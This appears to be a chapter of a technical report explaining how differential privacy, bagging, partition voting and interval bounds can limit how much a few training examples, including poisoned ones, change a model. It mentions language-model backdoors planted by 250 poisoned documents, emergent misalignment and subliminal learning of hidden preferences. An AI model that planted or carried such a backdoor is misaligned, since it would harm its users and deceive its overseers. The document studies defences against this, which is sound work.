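Researchers developed *differential privacy* to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. At each step of gradient descent, the usual version for neural networks, DP-SGD, *clips* the examples' gradients, which means scaling down any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). DP-SGD then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, so that the result reveals little about whether any one example was in the minibatch.

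Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set M of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ M] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ M] + δ.

The probabilities are over seeds, including the added noise. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. For example, let M contain every model that helps with a certain dangerous request, and suppose ε = 2 and δ is negligible. If 1% of seeds give such a model when a particular document is absent, at most about 7.4% do when it is present, because e² is about 7.4.

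This guarantee keeps the two distributions over models close, but individual models drawn from them may still differ widely. Suppose a procedure tosses a fair coin to choose between two models, and swaps the meanings of heads and tails whenever the number of training examples is odd. Each model has a probability of one half whatever the data, so ε = 0, the strongest guarantee possible. But if we fix the toss, removing one example always switches the model. Differential privacy therefore limits how much one example can change the distribution over models, but it doesn't guarantee that one model's safety test results will hold after retraining.

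The guarantee also weakens quickly when several examples change. Applying the definition once for each of k changed examples gives a factor of e^(kε), and δ grows as well. With ε = 2, changing two examples allows the 1% to rise to 55%. Changing ten gives a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, which allows a one-in-a-billion probability to rise to nearly 50%. The bound would rule out practically nothing for the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Keeping the factor for 250 examples below 2 would require an ε of about 0.003.

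### A privately trained language model

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, using differential privacy from the start of pretraining. According to *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), it was the first model of its size trained privately from scratch. Developers more often apply differential privacy only in fine-tuning, but *VaultGemma* (2025), the report on the model, warns that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, because a model may already have memorised private information that private fine-tuning doesn't erase.

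VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document or a person. The software packed documents into these sequences, so a long document could span several. It also drew some documents up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately. For a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times, the general rule gives a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

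Private training needs very large batches. VaultGemma's training added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit to each parameter's gradient. Across a billion parameters, the combined noise is about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient any one sequence could contribute. The useful signal has to stand out against this noise, so each step used about 518,000 sequences. Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to make such large batches practical.

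The cost in ability was large. These are percentage scores for VaultGemma and two models trained without privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy probably accounts for only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares how much of what the same three models write is factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and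 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 3's 51.9%.

In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorising its training data. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even approximate ones, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some.

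### Averaging over resampled datasets

In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman proposed *bagging*, short for "bootstrap aggregating", to stabilise any learning procedure. It draws many random samples, or *bags*, from the training data, trains a model on each, and averages their predictions. The earlier procedure answers "always yes" or "always no" according to the majority of 10,001 labels, so changing one label can reverse the answer when the labels are almost evenly split. If we instead run it on many bags, each containing half the data, and average the answers (yes = 1, no = 0), about half the bags give each answer, and changing one label moves the average by less than 0.01.

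Soloff and colleagues prove a guarantee for any procedure whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the share of the n training examples that goes into each bag. For every dataset and every test input, the share of training examples whose removal changes the prediction by more than ε is at most δ, provided that

δε² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

Here ε is a change in a prediction and δ is a share of the training examples, and neither is a privacy parameter. With 10,000 examples, bags half that size and δ = 1%, the formula gives ε = 0.05. So at most 100 examples can each change a given prediction by more than 0.05.

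The result holds because the examples' combined effect on the prediction is limited. Removing an example is equivalent to averaging only over the bags that lack it, so the example matters only to the extent that its presence in a bag is correlated with the bag's output. Different examples enter the bags almost independently, so each accounts for a separate part of the variance in the outputs. Since outputs between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, the squared changes from removing each example in turn add up to at most about 1/4 when the bags are half-size. A hundred examples that each change the prediction by 0.05 would reach that limit.

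Even with bagging, a single example can move the prediction by 0.5. Soloff and colleagues show this with a procedure that memorises its data, answering 1 for inputs it has seen and 0 for all others. If half the bags contain a given training example, the average answer for that input is 0.5, and removing the example lowers it to 0. The only worst-case bound that bagging provides for every procedure is p, the fraction of the data each model trains on. To guarantee that no example's effect exceeds 0.01, each model could train on no more than 1% of the data. Bagging therefore protects well against accidents that affect examples at random, but poorly against an attacker who picks the most influential one. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the average-case result from one removed example to several.

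In simulations with 500 training examples, deep decision trees were highly unstable before bagging and met the guarantee after it. A small neural network slightly violated the bound before bagging and became more stable with it. But the guarantee above assumes infinitely many bags. With about 4,800 bags, the formula still allows changes of up to 0.1 for all but 2% of the examples. Each bag needs its own model, and every model must run each time someone asks a question. Explaining the system's internal workings would mean studying 4,800 networks. Soloff and colleagues consider using this many bags unrealistic in practice.

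### Voting over separate parts of the data

Training each model on a separate part of the data also provides a guarantee against attackers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to a partition by a rule that depends only on that example, trains a model on each partition, and returns the answer with the most votes. Inserting or deleting an example affects only one partition, so it can change at most one vote.

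Suppose 35 of 50 models vote for one answer and 15 for another. Nine insertions or deletions can at worst narrow the vote to 26 to 24, which leaves the answer unchanged, but a tenth could produce a tie. In general, k insertions or deletions cannot change an answer that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may fall in different partitions, so a guarantee against nine changes covers only four replacements.

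The drawback is that each model trains on little data. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are easy to learn, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify, the number was nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least m clean examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can withstand only about N/m poisoned ones, whatever the method. Partition voting would come within a constant factor of this limit if it used the most data-efficient learner available.

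Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to a language model with a billion parameters that chooses a software tool for each request. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples might have done better, so we can't tell from this comparison how much partitioning lowered accuracy. Answering took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran the copies in turn, though enough processors working in parallel could remove the delay.

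The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could control every vote.

### Tracking every reachable model

Sosnin and colleagues instead calculate how much an attacker could have changed the outcome of a given training run. They specify which changes the attacker may make to the training data, then update a lower and an upper limit for every parameter at each training step. The parameters must lie between these limits whichever of the allowed changes the attacker makes.

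We can do this for the line through the origin, with the points (1,1), (2,2) and a third at x = 3 whose label may be anything from 3 to 6. Starting at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.01, the first step gives a slope between 0.28 and 0.46. After the second, the true range is 0.48 to 0.79. The simplest version of the calculation gives 0.43 to 0.84, because it pairs the lowest slope with a gradient computed at the highest one, a combination that no label could produce. These errors compound, and after ten steps the true range is about 0.62 wide while the calculated range is 6.9 wide, which is still a valid guarantee but too loose to be useful.

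Exact calculation avoids the problem but takes much longer. One test used 128 training examples, a model with 10 parameters, and an attacker who could flip one label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds, and its ranges for the ten parameters had a total width of 340. The exact method took 54 minutes and reduced this to 15. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also gives exact guarantees for standard training against a broad class of attacks.

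For larger models, Sosnin and colleagues use the fast intervals and often train only the final layers. They fine-tuned the last layer of a small network on retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from a new class whose labels might be wrong. Once an attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. On MNIST, computing the intervals took a few seconds, while partition voting required 3,000 models and about 20 hours. Partition voting gave the stronger guarantee in every comparison. These methods are still far from being able to provide guarantees for language model pretraining.

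### Penalties and shared starting points

Less demanding methods give weaker guarantees. For convex losses, a penalty on the squared parameters yields the 2L/(λn) bound, but that proof fails for a network with many minima. A developer can also fine-tune from a shared pretrained model and keep the parameters within a distance r of it. Any two fine-tuned models are then at most 2r apart, whatever their fine-tuning data. But this doesn't limit the effect of the pretraining data, and models with similar parameters can still behave differently, as the single crucial weight in Mistral-7B showed. The adjustments that raise metasmoothness make a model's response to changes in its training data easier to extrapolate but don't limit the size of that response.

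### Robustness against consistency

Some theoretical results indicate that these drawbacks are partly unavoidable, even if later research improves the methods.

Hable and Christmann proved that support vector machines are qualitatively robust when the penalty λ stays fixed but, under very mild conditions, lose this robustness if λ shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Every proof they knew of that support vector machines are *universally consistent*, meaning that their loss approaches the lowest possible for any source of data, uses a shrinking penalty. With a fixed penalty, the fitted function still converges as data accumulate, but generally to one with a higher loss than the best. *On the Stability of Bootstrap Estimators* (Christmann, Salibían-Barrera and Van Aelst, 2011) extended the robustness result to estimates from resampled data, again for a fixed penalty.

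A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose 0.1% of a hospital's patients have a rare symptom, x = 1, and the records list all of them as ill, with label 1. Everyone else has x = 0 and label 0. The model predicts θx, and training minimises

0.001(1 − θ)² + λθ².

The solution is θ = 0.001/(0.001 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the model predicts 0.01 for patients with the symptom, so those records have almost no effect. With λ = 0.00001, it predicts 0.99. The heavier penalty protects the model if the records are mistakes, but stops it from learning about the symptom if the symptom is real. A consistent method must eventually learn every such real pattern, however rare, so it can't remain insensitive to small fractions of its data.

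The conflict depends on how robustness is defined. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) studies classifiers designed to withstand limited disturbances to the training examples, and uses that robustness to give a new proof of consistency. The theorem also doesn't prevent a developer with a finite dataset from choosing a moderate penalty. In the hospital example, a pattern gets half its proper weight when its share of the data equals λ, so the developer is in effect choosing how rare a pattern can be before the model gives it little weight.

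### Rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, makes a related argument about single examples. He measures how strongly a procedure A memorises the label yᵢ of the training example xᵢ by

Pr[A(S) predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[A(S without example i) predicts yᵢ for xᵢ].

This is a form of leave-one-out sensitivity. A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only because it was in the training data.

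Feldman begins with the observation that collections of images and text are *long-tailed*, meaning that they contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. In a dataset of 50,000 bird photographs, many species or unusual poses will appear exactly once. Some of these make up about one in 50,000 of all bird photographs, so a model that learns from them will do better on new photographs of the same kind. Others are so unusual that they will almost never recur, and learning them is useless. The learner can't tell from a single photograph whether its kind will recur, so it has to fit the useless ones to avoid missing the useful ones. It also does better to fit a label that may be wrong, as long as the label is more likely to be right than any alternative and the rest of the data doesn't settle the question.

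Feldman calculates how much a model's error rises when it doesn't fit rare examples. The calculation uses a standard long-tailed distribution over 50,000 kinds of example, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. Each of these that the model doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten possible labels, a model that ignores all of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

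Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation directly. With ε = 0.1, one example can raise the probability of the right label among ten from 10% to at most about 11%. At VaultGemma's ε = 2 the ceiling would be 74%, which leaves room for a model to learn the label from that one example. But ε = 2 still keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million guess, such as a stranger's telephone number, below eight in a million. Feldman cites privately trained classifiers that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained normally. His theory also predicts that accuracy drops more for smaller groups, because their examples are more often the only ones of their kind.

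Later experiments support much of this. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), the first to check the theory on language tasks, finds that the most strongly memorised examples tend to be atypical, and that removing them hurts accuracy more than removing random ones. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) surveys other experiments with similar results, in which the examples that were hardest for models to predict from the rest of the data were more atypical. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples may even help with cases that never occurred in training, because a model can combine what it has memorised about separate rare features.

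How widely the argument applies is less certain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets, and that memorising wrong labels can do harm when there are many of them. Feldman's argument also assumes that the rare example's label can't be inferred from the rest of the data. A large pretrained model may already have learned enough about birds to recognise a species from a written description, which would make the one photograph less important.

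Sensitivity alone doesn't distinguish examples worth learning from ones to ignore. *SoK* (2023) explains that practically every rare example strongly affects the model's answer to that same example, whether it is valuable, useless or mislabelled. The valuable ones also help the model with other inputs, but a developer can check this only with suitable test cases.

### Safety training under a uniform limit

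Developers want a small set of correct examples to change a model a lot and a small set of malicious ones to change it very little, but a uniform bound limits both equally. Suppose safety training has to lower the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 1%, and the developer wants to be sure that 250 malicious examples can't raise it by more than one percentage point. The bound K must then be at most 0.004 points per example. Under that limit, lowering the rate by 49 points takes at least 12,250 correct examples, which is 49 times the number of malicious ones.

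12,250 examples isn't many for a large laboratory, but the bound would also rule out some of the quickest repairs. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 200 harmless examples to remove emergent misalignment from a model, as measured by their tests. If those 200 examples had lowered the rate of harmful answers by 49 points, K would have to be at least 0.245, and the bound would then allow 250 malicious examples to raise the rate by 61 points.

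### Limiting only some of the data

One way to reduce the loss in performance is to limit the model's sensitivity only to data that the developer doesn't trust. Privacy research often makes a similar distinction, protecting private records but using public text without restriction. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses the private data, under differential privacy, to choose the proportions in which to mix 16 kinds of public text. A model with 355 million parameters pretrains on the mixture without restriction, then fine-tunes on the private data under differential privacy. For a collection of company emails with ε = 1, this lowered perplexity by about 13% compared with mixing the public sources equally, which recovered some of the performance lost to privacy.

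To use this arrangement for safety, a developer would treat its own examples like the public text and documents from strangers like the private records. If the model trains on the untrusted data first, later training that doesn't reuse them preserves their differential privacy guarantee, so safety training can be as forceful as the developer likes. But strangers wrote most of the pretraining data. Protecting against all of it would reduce the model's performance roughly as much as it did VaultGemma's, and the guarantee would still weaken as the number of malicious sequences grew. The arrangement is more attractive when the untrusted part is small, such as feedback from users or a customer's files. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* studies a case like this, fine-tuning a large pretrained code model on private code.

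Partition voting can make the same distinction. In Levine and Feizi's version for attackers who can change labels but not images, every model trains on all the images but uses only the labels in its own partition. A developer could similarly give a set of trusted safety examples to all 50 models while confining each untrusted example to one, so that an untrusted example could change at most one vote but a trusted one could influence all 50. The drawback that Feldman describes would then apply only to the untrusted data. If a rare fact appears once there, 49 of the 50 models never train on it and will probably outvote the one that does.

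A method can also limit only harmful changes. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish *stability*, where the output doesn't change at all, from *validity*, where an attacker can't cause a specified harmful output. They divided a set of human preferences into 20 partitions and trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B on each. With five altered examples, plain majority voting guaranteed that the first token would stay the same for 45% of prompts, and adding run-off votes raised this to 91%. Plain voting guaranteed for 98.5% of prompts that the first token wouldn't become that of a specified unsafe answer. The two tests used slightly different sampling settings, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Validity allows a model to change from one acceptable answer to another, or from an unsafe answer to a refusal. But someone has to list the harmful outputs in advance, and an attacker may want one that isn't on the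 list.

Voting also provides a separate guarantee for each answer, so the developer doesn't have to require the same stability for every answer. A system could act on a 35–15 vote and refer a 26–24 vote to a person. Ghitu and Wicker suggest a similar approach for a financial assistant, which would mark the parts of a proposed payment that a small amount of poisoned data could have altered.

Limits on untrusted data depend on the developer's judgement of what to trust. In the experiments on subliminal learning, filtered number sequences passed on a preference for owls. A developer might reasonably have trusted those sequences, and then no limit would have applied to them.
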